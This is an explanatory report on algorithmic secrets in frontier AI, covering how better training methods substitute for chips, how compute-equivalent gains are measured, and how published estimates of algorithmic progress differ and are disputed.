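# Algorithmic secrets as a strategic asset: how better training methods cut the compute needed for frontier AI, and whether rivals can be kept from them

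## What an algorithmic secret is and how it substitutes for chips

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method or finding that lets its holder train an artificial intelligence (AI) model to a given level of capability with less computation than others need, or give a model capabilities that others cannot. AI developers guard these secrets for commercial reasons. Governments have begun to care about them too, because a good enough method can substitute for extra chips, which are expensive and which the United States restricts from export to China.

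### What goes into a training run

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that together turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training begins with random weights. Software feeds the model some text, measures how far its predictions missed, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. The whole process is called a training run. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, comes after the main pass over text and also uses chips. A frontier run, meant to produce a model that matches or exceeds the best existing ones, can occupy many thousands of chips for months.

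Chips are the largest cost of developing a frontier model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that, for several leading models, computing hardware made up 47–64% of the development cost, including experiments. Research staff made up 29–49%, including their shares in the company, and energy only 2–6%. Widely quoted costs often leave out the experiments. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, and noted that this excluded earlier research and test runs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares that figure with an analysts' estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

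Analysts measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The similar abbreviation FLOPS means operations per second and describes hardware speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) spells out the difference because the two are easy to confuse. For a language model, training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) used this rule to estimate compute for models whose size and data were public. For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 35 days to do this.

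Compute is counted in operations rather than dollars or chips because prices change and chips differ in speed, while the number of operations in a training run is fixed. A developer can also calculate that number before the run begins, and outsiders can verify it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists both advantages in proposing compute as a yardstick for regulators. The most important advantage it lists, that compute tracks capability, is also the most disputed. *Observational Scaling Laws* found good support for it within a single family of models built to one recipe, where a composite of test scores rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute brought roughly the same improvement. However, families differ in how much capability they get from the same number of operations, and training methods contribute to that difference.

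### Four things a rival could obtain

The file of weights is the most obvious target. Whoever has it can run the model and fine-tune it for new purposes without doing their own research. The file is much less useful for building the next model, because it reveals the model's design but not the steps used to train it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that stealing GPT-4's weights without the training recipe would do little for China. He expected that to change once a model could do AI research.

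A rival who obtained the training data instead would save the labour of collecting and cleaning it, and would benefit from the developer's choices about what to keep without learning how the developer made them. The rival would still have to pay for a training run and know how to conduct one.

The training code is most valuable together with its settings, such as the shape of the model, the size of each adjustment to the weights, and the order and mixture of the data. A rival with the code, the settings, and enough chips and data could repeat the training run without understanding why each choice was right. A complete pipeline can be tens of thousands of lines long, some of them written for one company's hardware, but the valuable part may be much smaller. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code"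 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

Ideas are smaller still. Experts at a 2025 RAND workshop said that something as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying nearly all current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. An engineer who hears that a technique works, and roughly how, still has to write the code, find the settings and run the tests, but can skip the approaches that fail.

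Algorithmic secrets consist of code, settings and ideas, including ideas about how to select data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define "algorithmic insights" in nearly the same way, excluding weights and raw datasets but including methods of curating data. Their term is broader in that it also covers ways to run a finished model more cheaply. Their example of a valuable method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer. An adversary who learned of it before publication would not have gained a model to deploy, but could have improved every language model they went on to train. They add that a stolen method is directly useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. A thief without these could still sell it to someone who has them.

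### Putting a method on the same scale as chips

Suppose an established method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score, and a new one needs only 2.5 × 10²³. The new method needs a quarter of the compute, so researchers say it has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. For a developer, this is as good as having four times as many chips. In the earlier example, 250 chips would do the work of 1,000 in the same 35 days.

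Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the general definition. Take an old method A, a new method A′, and a budget of C operations for a run with A. The compute-equivalent gain is a function, written f(C), that gives the factor by which a developer who switches to A′ can divide this budget and still end up with an equally good model:

compute needed with A′ = C / f(C).

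We write the gain as a function f rather than a single number because it may depend on the size of the run. If f is constant, a test on small models shows how much compute the method will save on a large one. If f grows with C, the small test understates the saving, and describing something as "a 4× method" means little without the amount of compute at which that figure holds.

In practice, researchers rarely have two models that perform exactly alike. Davidson, Denain and colleagues, who introduced the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), instead looked for cases in which a smaller model with an enhancement beat a larger model without it. If the larger model used five times as much training compute, the enhancement is worth at least a fivefold increase in training compute.

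The industry usually calls such an improvement a "compute multiplier". Amodei writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that every frontier company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2×, and once in a while one of about 10×. He sees such results firsthand, but outsiders cannot check his figures. The gains also don't simply multiply when methods are combined. When Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of improvements in small models, the total gain was 7.9×, compared with 21.7× if the separate gains had multiplied. The value of a stolen method therefore depends on which others the thief already uses.

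The measure cannot capture two kinds of improvement. Sometimes the old method levels off, and no amount of extra compute will bring it up to the new one. The function then has no finite value, and the secret is of the second kind in the definition, which makes a capability available only to its holder. Other methods save chips without reducing the number of operations. FlashAttention, a published technique that reorganises how a chip reads and writes memory, shortens a run but leaves its FLOP count unchanged, so a measure based on FLOP does not register the saving. Amodei's looser usage, which is based on dollars, would include it.

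Effective compute combines chips and methods in one quantity by multiplying training compute by the compute-equivalent gain over a fixed reference method. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP with a gain of 4 has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount the reference method would have needed for the same result. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) states that if better methods halve the compute needed for a fixed performance every year, effective compute doubles every year.

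Researchers often express progress as a halving time. If the compute requirement halves every h months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) each year. A halving time of eight months, which Gundlach and colleagues quote from earlier work on language models, gives 2^1.5, or 2.83× a year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues round this to threefold.

### What the rate does to a billion-dollar capability

The table shows how the cost of training a capability that takes $1 billion of computing today would fall at three rates of progress in training methods, if chip prices stayed fixed.

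| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until $10 million is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | $333 million | $111 million | 4.2 years |
| 10× | $100 million | $10 million | 2 years |
| 60× | $17 million | about $280,000 | 1.1 years |

The first rate is close to the one implied by the eight-month halving time. The second is the best guess in a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. That estimate also counts post-training and has an 80% credible interval of 2× to 50×. The third is just beyond that interval and serves as an extreme case. After two years at the slowest rate, only well-funded companies and states can afford the capability, while at the fastest rate it costs about as much as a house.

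The table covers only the computing for one successful run, and the cost shares above show that staff, experiments and data add a lot to the total. Its figures also apply only to a developer who knows the latest methods at the time of the run. A developer still using today's methods two years from now will pay the full $1 billion. At the slowest rate of improvement, two years of accumulated know-how therefore save $889 million on a single run, an advantage that secrecy is meant to preserve.

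The table holds capability fixed, but the frontier moves, so the table doesn't imply that frontier runs get cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two effects of better methods. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that every actor gets more from the money it already spends. In the paper's illustration, the biggest investor reaches a capability first. By the time an actor with a moderate budget reaches it, the biggest investor has moved on to something substantially better.

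Whether large developers spend the saving or keep it is an economic question. Amodei thinks they spend all of it and more. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence falls about 4× a year while spending grows something like 10× a year. If chip prices are again held fixed, those rates together would multiply the effective compute of the largest runs by 40 every year. He was arguing for export controls on chips at the time, and the case for them is stronger if the best models always need the most chips. But his reasoning does not depend on his motives. As long as a smarter model earns enough to repay a larger run, developers have a reason to put the saving toward more capability.

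### How training methods became a security question

Through the 2010s, researchers at companies and universities published their methods. The transformer and the work that launched reinforcement learning from human feedback both appeared in papers published in 2017. This openness continued into the next decade. A 2020 paper described how a language model's performance improves with its size, data and compute, and in 2022 the Chinchilla paper, named after the model it introduced, showed how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more text. Both results help developers save compute, and anyone could read them.

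National security analysts were already considering algorithms. In 2020 Ben Buchanan, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, described AI as the product of a triad of computing power, data and algorithms. Policymakers focused on chips first. Chips are physical objects that come from a handful of suppliers, and the United States began restricting sales of advanced ones to China in 2022. Controls of that kind could hardly apply to a published method.

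Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that everything had been published until a couple of years earlier, but that the leading laboratories had since stopped releasing their advances. Rivals might therefore have to steal the methods, and he thought this was easy and could be worth more to China than a cluster of chips ten times larger. He compared the moment with 1939 and 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard pressed his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission for fear that Nazi Germany would use the results, and Niels Bohr replied that secrecy must never enter physics. Aschenbrenner sided with Szilard and predicted that within a few years Americans would see that these methods deserved the same protection as the blueprints of a B-21 bomber.

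## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

The $889 million saving in the example above depends on the compute requirement falling 3× a year. At that rate, a developer two years behind must spend nine times as much as the leader for the same result. At 1.2× a year, it would spend only 44% more. Published estimates range from below 2× a year to about 60×.

Researchers infer the rate at which compute requirements fall from existing models, because developers don't retrain old designs at today's scale to see how they would perform. For each model, researchers need a release date, a measure of capability and an estimate of training compute. There are two common ways to calculate the rate from these data.

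### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who has worked on several of the estimates below, calls the simpler approach "lines on a graph". An analyst picks a level of capability, such as a score of 50 on some test, and finds the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The analyst plots these models' training compute, on a logarithmic scale, against their release dates and fits a line to the points. The slope of the line gives the rate at which the required compute falls.

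Suppose the first model to reach a given capability level came out in January 2024 and took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, another reached it in July with 3 × 10²⁴, and a third in January 2025 with 10²⁴. The compute needed fell at a rate of 10× per year. Real models rarely have identical scores, so the analyst accepts any model whose score is within a narrow band.

This approach doesn't require a theory of how compute produces capability, but only a handful of models set records at each capability level, so one unusual model can shift the trend line substantially. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI released Grok 4. GPT-5 performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. That pair alone would imply a fivefold gain in a month, or about 244-million-fold in a year, which is far faster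 than training methods improved. More likely, xAI used more compute than the best methods of the time required.

Missing models also distort the line. Many developers keep their training compute secret, and analysts have to leave out any model whose compute they cannot estimate. If one of the missing models reached the capability level early and with little compute, the line starts too high and falls too steeply.

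### Fitting a scaling law to the calendar

The other approach uses every model in the dataset, including the wasteful ones, but it needs an assumption about how size and data turn into performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, started from the scaling law in the Chinchilla paper:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting each token of a text, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The term A / N^α is the extra error from having a finite model, and B / D^β is the extra error from having finite data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these errors shrink as N and D grow. If β is 0.37, for example, doubling the data cuts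 B / D^β by about 23%.

Better methods enter through the calendar. Ho and colleagues assume that each parameter and each token does more work as the years pass:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the model's publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are yearly growth rates estimated in the fit. N_eff and D_eff replace N and D in the scaling law. Because training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, and the compute needed for a fixed loss falls by a factor of e^(α′ + β′) each year. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

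To fit the equation, Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard text collections, two from Wikipedia and the third the Penn Treebank. They had all the necessary figures for 231 models. Because some papers report many near-identical models, the researchers kept at most three from each paper, which removed about 50 more. They then tried around 90 variants of the equation, testing each by leaving out a model, fitting the equation to the rest and predicting the missing result.

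With their preferred variant, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023 (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

The calendar approach came from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), in which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found that the compute needed for a given level of image recognition halved every nine months, a fall of about 2.5× a year. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had estimated a slower rate for the same field in 2020. They re-implemented popular image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The requirement had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7× a year.

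Ho and colleagues also tested whether the pace of progress changed by letting the rate differ before and after a cutoff year. They estimated much faster progress after the start of 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, but the other cutoffs they tried between 2016 and 2020 made little difference. They had too little data to rule out a modest speed-up.

They are also careful about long extrapolations. Extending their trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that better methods were worth 22,000 times as much compute, while the physical compute in large runs grew about a million-fold. But no model in their data matches another's performance with as little as 1/10,000 of the compute. This may be partly because some methods help only in large runs, so nobody could use them to shrink a model that far.

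### Why the same study has two intervals

The preprint gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, and the version that Ho and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. The published interval is wider, even though the change from 95% to 90% would by itself have made it narrower.

The published headline differs from the preprint's mainly in the kind of uncertainty it covers. The preprint's interval comes from the preferred equation alone, so it reflects noise in the data but not doubt about the equation's form. For the published headline, Ho and colleagues pooled the results of many variants of the equation, so the interval also reflects doubt about which variant is right. The pooled median is 7.5 months, with a range of 1.7 to 22.5. The preferred equation alone, refitted to updated data, gives 6.1 months and a 90% interval of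 3.3 to 11.3, which is no wider than the preprint's.

As yearly rates, the preprint's interval is 1.8× to 6.4× and the published one is about 1.5× to 64×. Nearly all the widening is at the fast end, which Ho and colleagues say there is reason to doubt. As a check, they drew lines through models that matched two older ones, Megatron-LM and ALiBi. The lines gave halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months, or about 2.0× and 1.7× a year. Both rates are slower than the central estimate but within the published interval.

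### Estimates based on benchmarks

A model's error on Wikipedia text is a poor guide to whether it can write software or solve a physics problem, and it does not reflect most of what post-training adds. More recent estimates therefore use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. But a benchmark can only compare models from a short period, because a test that separates today's models is too hard for older ones and often too easy for new ones within a year or two.

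*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al.) puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so that two models can be compared even if they haven't been given the same test. It uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A model's expected score is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and it rises or falls along an S-shaped curve as capability goes above or below that level.

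The next step is to separate compute from methods. Ho and colleagues write a model's capability C as

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the amount of capability that extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the method. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). To find k, they looked only at models trained with the same recipe at different sizes, so that differences in method could not interfere. They had enough data for three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

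So Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 6× a year, but it depends heavily on k. The estimate is 4× using only the Llama 2 models and 20× using only Llama 3.1. They could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different, and kept it because they had no strong reason to drop it. Including the statistical error within each family, the estimates run from 1× to 50×.

They also tried other calculations on much the same data. Estimating k from all models together, instead of within families, gave 2.7×. They expected this to be too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the calculation attributes some of the benefit of the methods to the compute. A regression on compute and release date gave 20×. Drawing lines through the cheapest models in ten capability bands gave rates from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. The choice of calculation can apparently change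 the estimated rate sevenfold, even before accounting for sampling error.

The fastest of the recent estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Scher fitted a line for each capability level through models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index of benchmark scores from the company Artificial Analysis. The median slope was a fall of 16× a year, and a mean with weights that Scher chose by judgment was about 60×. The two differ so much because extreme slopes affect a mean far more than a median. One capability level gave a fall of about 30,000× a year, which Epoch AI treats as an obvious outlier. After also considering other work, Scher expected a fall of 20× over the following year, with an 80%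 interval of 2× to 200×.

*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and others, is often quoted alongside these estimates, but it concerns the cost of running models, not training them. It found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance was falling 5× to 10× a year. After accounting for competition between sellers and cheaper hardware, it attributed about 3× a year to better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, a LessWrong post, proposes that this 3× is mostly distillation: as the largest models improve, so do the small models trained on their outputs, which then pass successive quality thresholds. If so, the figure is a poor guide to how much compute a developer would save on a frontier training run.

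### The estimates side by side

The table converts halving times to yearly rates.

| Estimate | What it covers | Models from | Yearly fall | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | None given here |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) | Image recognition | Up to 2022 | 2.5× | None given here |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 preprint | Pre-training, error on text | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.4× (95%) |
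| Ho and colleagues, NeurIPS version | Pre-training, error on text | 2012–2023 | About 3× | 1.5× to 64× (90%) |
| Ho and colleagues, *Rosetta Stone* | Benchmarks, without distilled models | 2023–2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× across model families |
| MIRI (Scher) | Benchmarks, catch-up progress | 2023–2025 | 16× median, about 60× weighted mean | 2× to 200× (80%), around an overall view of 20× |
| Gundlach and others, *The Price of Progress* | Running a model, not training it | Not directly comparable | About 3× | None given here |
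| Amodei (2025) | Cost of a given level of intelligence | Basis not public | About 4× | None |
| Epoch AI (Ho, February 2026) | All training, as a judgment | Draws on earlier studies | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 2024 study leaves out post-training. Benchmark scores reflect the benefits of post-training, but the compute figures mostly exclude the compute it uses, because developers publish so little about it. When a developer uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning and the model's scores rise, the calculation treats the rise as a reduction in the training compute needed. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also use more compute each time they run, and that isn't counted as training compute either.

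Benchmarks can also overstate the progress of newer models, because developers know which tests their customers and rivals look at and can train for those tests without making the model better at much else. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing nine benchmarks on which leading developers had reported results with ten on which they had not. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported tests, a difference that could easily be chance, while the frontier was advancing by about 0.55 units a year. Even so, with k at 0.168, a gain of 0.12 units is equivalent to about a doubling of training compute, so a bias of that size would noticeably inflate the yearly rate if it had built up over only a year or two.

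The slower language-model figures also come from older models, released up to 2023, while the faster ones come from models released since then. Ho thinks it possible that methods improved faster once developers began putting more effort into post-training. But the newer studies also measure capability differently, so they cannot show how much of the apparent speed-up is real. None of the datasets in the table includes a model released after 2025.

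### Catching up is different from moving the frontier

Scher estimates catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. This is fairly easy to observe because both the earlier model and the one that matches it with less compute exist. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the best model anyone could train with a given amount of compute. Measuring it properly requires knowing what an old method would have achieved with an amount of compute that nobody used with it at the time. Researchers can only approximate this, usually by training small models with old and new methods and extrapolating.

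Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier for several reasons. The follower knows that the capability is possible, and may know roughly how the leader reached it. The follower may also be able to train on the leader's outputs. Suppose the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI notes that distilling that model can give others the same capability with less compute, but does not allow a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP to train anything better. Distillation therefore speeds up catch-up but hardly advances the frontier. Sometimes the model being matched was also trained inefficiently, as Grok 4 may have been, which makes the next developer look unusually efficient by comparison.

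Distillation probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 6× and 60×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its main estimate, and including them lowered the rate from 6× to about 5×. Ho and colleagues warn that this comparison is shaky because developers often don't disclose whether they distilled a model, so some models counted as undistilled may have been distilled. The choice of method seems to matter at least as much. Their line-drawing exercise gave 10× on the same data that gave 6× in the main calculation.

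Catch-up progress shows how soon developers with less money can reach a given capability. Anyone who can query a stronger model can get some of the reduction in compute, so catch-up progress is not a measure of the value of secret methods.

### Whitfill's objection

In the 2024 study's equation, methods improve smoothly over time, and all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers clearly differ and that the differences may not average out. A developer tests its methods on small runs before deciding how large the main run should be, so the size of the main run may depend on the quality of the methods, which the analyst cannot see.

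Estimates of how fast training methods improve can be too high when developers with worse methods compensate by using more data. One developer with excellent methods might train on 1 trillion tokens, while another with poor methods needs 10 trillion to reach the same loss in the same year. An analyst who sees only the data sizes and the losses will conclude that ten times as much data achieves almost nothing. The analyst will then attribute too much of the large improvement in models between 2012 and 2023 to better methods.

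If the developer with the excellent methods also has the 10 trillion tokens, its model will be much better than its rival's because of both. An analyst who attributes the whole difference to the data will underestimate how much methods have improved. So the published estimates of progress in methods are too low if better laboratories use more compute, and too high only if they use less.

Whitfill makes the argument precise for the data term, ignoring the error floor E and treating the model as very large. The equation then becomes

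ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year (Y − Y₀) − βε

where β_year is the yearly fall in the logarithm of the loss when the amount of data stays the same, and ε is how far a developer's methods are above or below the average for that year. The rate of progress is β_year / β. An analyst who leaves out ε will get this ratio wrong whenever ε is correlated with ln D. Under mild conditions, Whitfill proves that a positive correlation makes the estimate too low and a negative one makes it too high. The same reasoning applies to the number of parameters.

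The correlation could be positive or negative. Rich developers may have both the largest datasets and the best researchers, which would make it positive. But a developer that already leads because of its methods has less need to pay for a larger run, and one that is behind may try to catch up by paying for one, which would make it negative. Whitfill simulated both cases, using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true growth rate of 45% a year. The method's estimate was 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much developers are assumed to differ, and Whitfill advises against taking them too seriously.

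Controlled experiments that vary the amount of data but keep the method the same put β, the exponent on data, at about 0.37. The 2024 study's fit puts it at about 0.04, which would mean that doubling the data cuts the data term by less than 3% instead of 23%. If the gap exists because better developers have been using less data, the study's estimate of how fast the compute requirement falls is too high by a factor of about nine (0.37 / 0.04).

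This factor applies to the growth rate, not to the 3× multiple itself, so dividing by nine turns a 3× yearly fall into one of about 1.13×. The time it takes for the compute needed to halve rises from under eight months to nearly six years. A capability that costs $1 billion to train today would still cost about $780 million after two years, so keeping methods secret would give very little advantage on any single run.

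Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass, since the experiments and the historical data could disagree for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the sizes of the models in their dataset. It may also be low because most of their fits set the error floor, E, to zero, whereas the experimental exponent describes only the error above the floor. Leaving out the floor lowers the estimate of β, but it lowers the estimate of β_year in much the same proportion, so their ratio need not change much. When Ho and colleagues included the floor, their halving times stayed about the same. A low β is therefore weaker evidence of a ninefold error than it first appears.

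### How Ho answers, and what he now believes

In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to his own paper. He replies that other approaches also point to the compute needed falling severalfold each year, and that this agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has the most relevant of these calculations, because it measures the effect of compute within families of models that share a recipe, where the effect of better methods can't be mistaken for that of more compute. The result was still 6× a year. The paper's simple regression on compute and release date, which doesn't separate the two effects in this way, gave 20×. That difference is in the direction Whitfill's ninefold case requires, but it is much smaller. In terms of growth rates, 20× is only about 1.7 times as fast as 6×. The comparison is rough,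 since the two calculations use different sets of models and the within-family one depends on just twelve Llama models.

Later in 2025, Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker fitted a statistical model and estimated the rate at 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 2× to 40×. The agreement among all these studies is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because at least two of them rely on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, so errors in those estimates would affect both.

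Ho's other piece of evidence compares two OpenAI models instead of using a large dataset. gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about the same training compute as GPT-3, released in 2020, but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. To express that difference in compute, Epoch AI looked at how MMLU scores rose with pre-training compute among OpenAI's earlier models, leaving out reasoning models. From this trend, it estimated that matching the newer score with GPT-3's methods would have taken roughly 2× to 5× more compute for each year between the two releases.

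Over five years, that is a gain of between 30-fold and 3,000-fold. At Whitfill's slowest rate, the gain would have been less than twofold, which is hard to reconcile with the difference in scores. But the comparison involves only two models and one exam. It also includes any benefit from post-training and from data that resembles exam questions, neither of which the 2024 study tried to measure. The comparison is good evidence against a very slow rate for training as a whole, but much weaker evidence about pre-training methods alone.

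Ho's best guess of 10× a year is tentative. It is higher than the central estimates in both of his own papers, partly because neither fully captures post-training. His interval of 2× to 50× excludes Whitfill's slow case but is still wide. A developer two years ahead of its rivals would need a quarter of their compute at the bottom of the range and 1/2,500 of it at the top.

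## Why the largest savings appear only in large training runs

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho estimates that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 10× a year, which would be a millionfold in six years. He finds this hard to reconcile with the fact that OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek's V3, released almost six years apart, are not very different in design. Better data is one explanation he considers plausible. Another is that a few methods save more compute in larger training runs, so developers got bigger savings each year by training bigger models, without having to invent much.

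The main evidence for the second explanation comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who tried to identify which inventions accounted for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for language models up to 2023.

### Taking a modern model apart

An ablation experiment removes one part of a system and measures how much worse the system gets. Gundlach and colleagues took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and replaced its modern refinements one at a time with older equivalents. After each replacement, they retuned the size of the weight adjustments and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the altered versions could reach.

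Every refinement cut the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. The largest saving, 1.87×, came from changing when the model performs normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside it within a stable range. Older Transformers normalise after each layer's main calculation and newer ones before it. Adam, a rule for adjusting the weights that gives each weight its own step size, saved 1.67× over the simpler rule it replaced. Rotary encoding, a way to represent each token's position in the text, saved 1.44×, and a newer mathematical function inside the layers saved 1.17×. Different schedules for shrinking the weight adjustments during a run differed by less than 5%. Gundlach and colleagues also noticed that papers introducing a method tend to report larger savings than later papers that test it alongside others.

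The savings are smaller still when refinements are combined. The researchers reversed four refinements at once to get something like the Transformer of 2017. Their results from reversing each one separately implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the curves they fitted to their training runs showed a difference of only 1.33 times. Comparing individual runs directly gave 2.7 times, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. They guess that it arises because the parts of a modern model suit one another. An old part would then probably perform worse in a modern model than it did in the 2017 one, so testing refinements by swapping in one old part at a time would overrate them.

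Including the switch to the Transformer from its predecessor brought the measured total to 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues then made generous allowances for methods they could not test, but their total was still below 100×, far short of 22,000×.

### Two lines with different slopes

Before the Transformer, the standard design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. A Transformer can compare each token directly with all the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes on the same web text. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had about 20 million.

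The modern Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grows with the quality of the model being trained, so a single multiplier cannot describe it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach the harder target of 4.4.

Each design followed a curve of the form

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

where L is again the loss, C is training compute and A is a constant. The 1.9 is the estimated error floor, so the left side is the error still left to remove. The scaling exponent α sets how quickly that remaining error falls as compute grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer.

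With ten times the compute, an LSTM's remaining error falls by about 14% and a Transformer's by about 19%. This small difference compounds as compute grows. Halving the remaining error takes about 31,000 times as much compute for an LSTM and about 1,700 times as much for a Transformer, so each halving makes the Transformer's advantage another 18 times larger.

Both designs form straight lines on a chart with logarithmic scales, and the Transformer's line is steeper. A method that saves the same proportion at every scale would move the line sideways without changing its slope. Most of the refinements since 2017 seem to be of this kind. Reversing four of them changed the Transformer's exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089. Changing the rule for adjusting the weights also made little difference to the slope.

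### How to divide a compute budget

Another large saving came from changing how developers divide a fixed compute budget between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised spending most of any increase in compute on a larger model. Two years later, the Chinchilla paper concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate.

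Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the older advice wastes. They assumed the Chinchilla paper's equation for the loss is correct, worked out the loss a developer would get by following Kaplan's rule, and found the smallest compute budget that could have achieved the same loss. The table applies their formulas to three compute budgets.

| Training compute | Kaplan's rule | Chinchilla's rule | Gain from switching |
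|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 270 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | 230 million parameters, 7 billion tokens | Almost none |
| 10²² FLOP | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 5 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 3.4× |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 41 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 18× |

The two rules give nearly the same answer at the small compute budgets Kaplan and colleagues used in their experiments, but they diverge as budgets grow. Later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's rule to the small size of the models, a parameter count that left some parameters out, and a warm-up phase of fixed length at the start of each run. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer who relied on the small experiments would have wasted about 94% of the compute.

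### Adding up eleven years

To estimate the total gain by 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to roughly 10²² FLOP, the size that Epoch AI's trend line for notable models gives for that year, though the largest runs of 2023 were far bigger. Moving from the LSTM to a Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule accounts for a gain of 352×, switching to Chinchilla's rule for 3.7×, and all the other improvements they counted for 2.6×. Together these multiply to about 3,360×, or roughly 2.1× a year since 2012.

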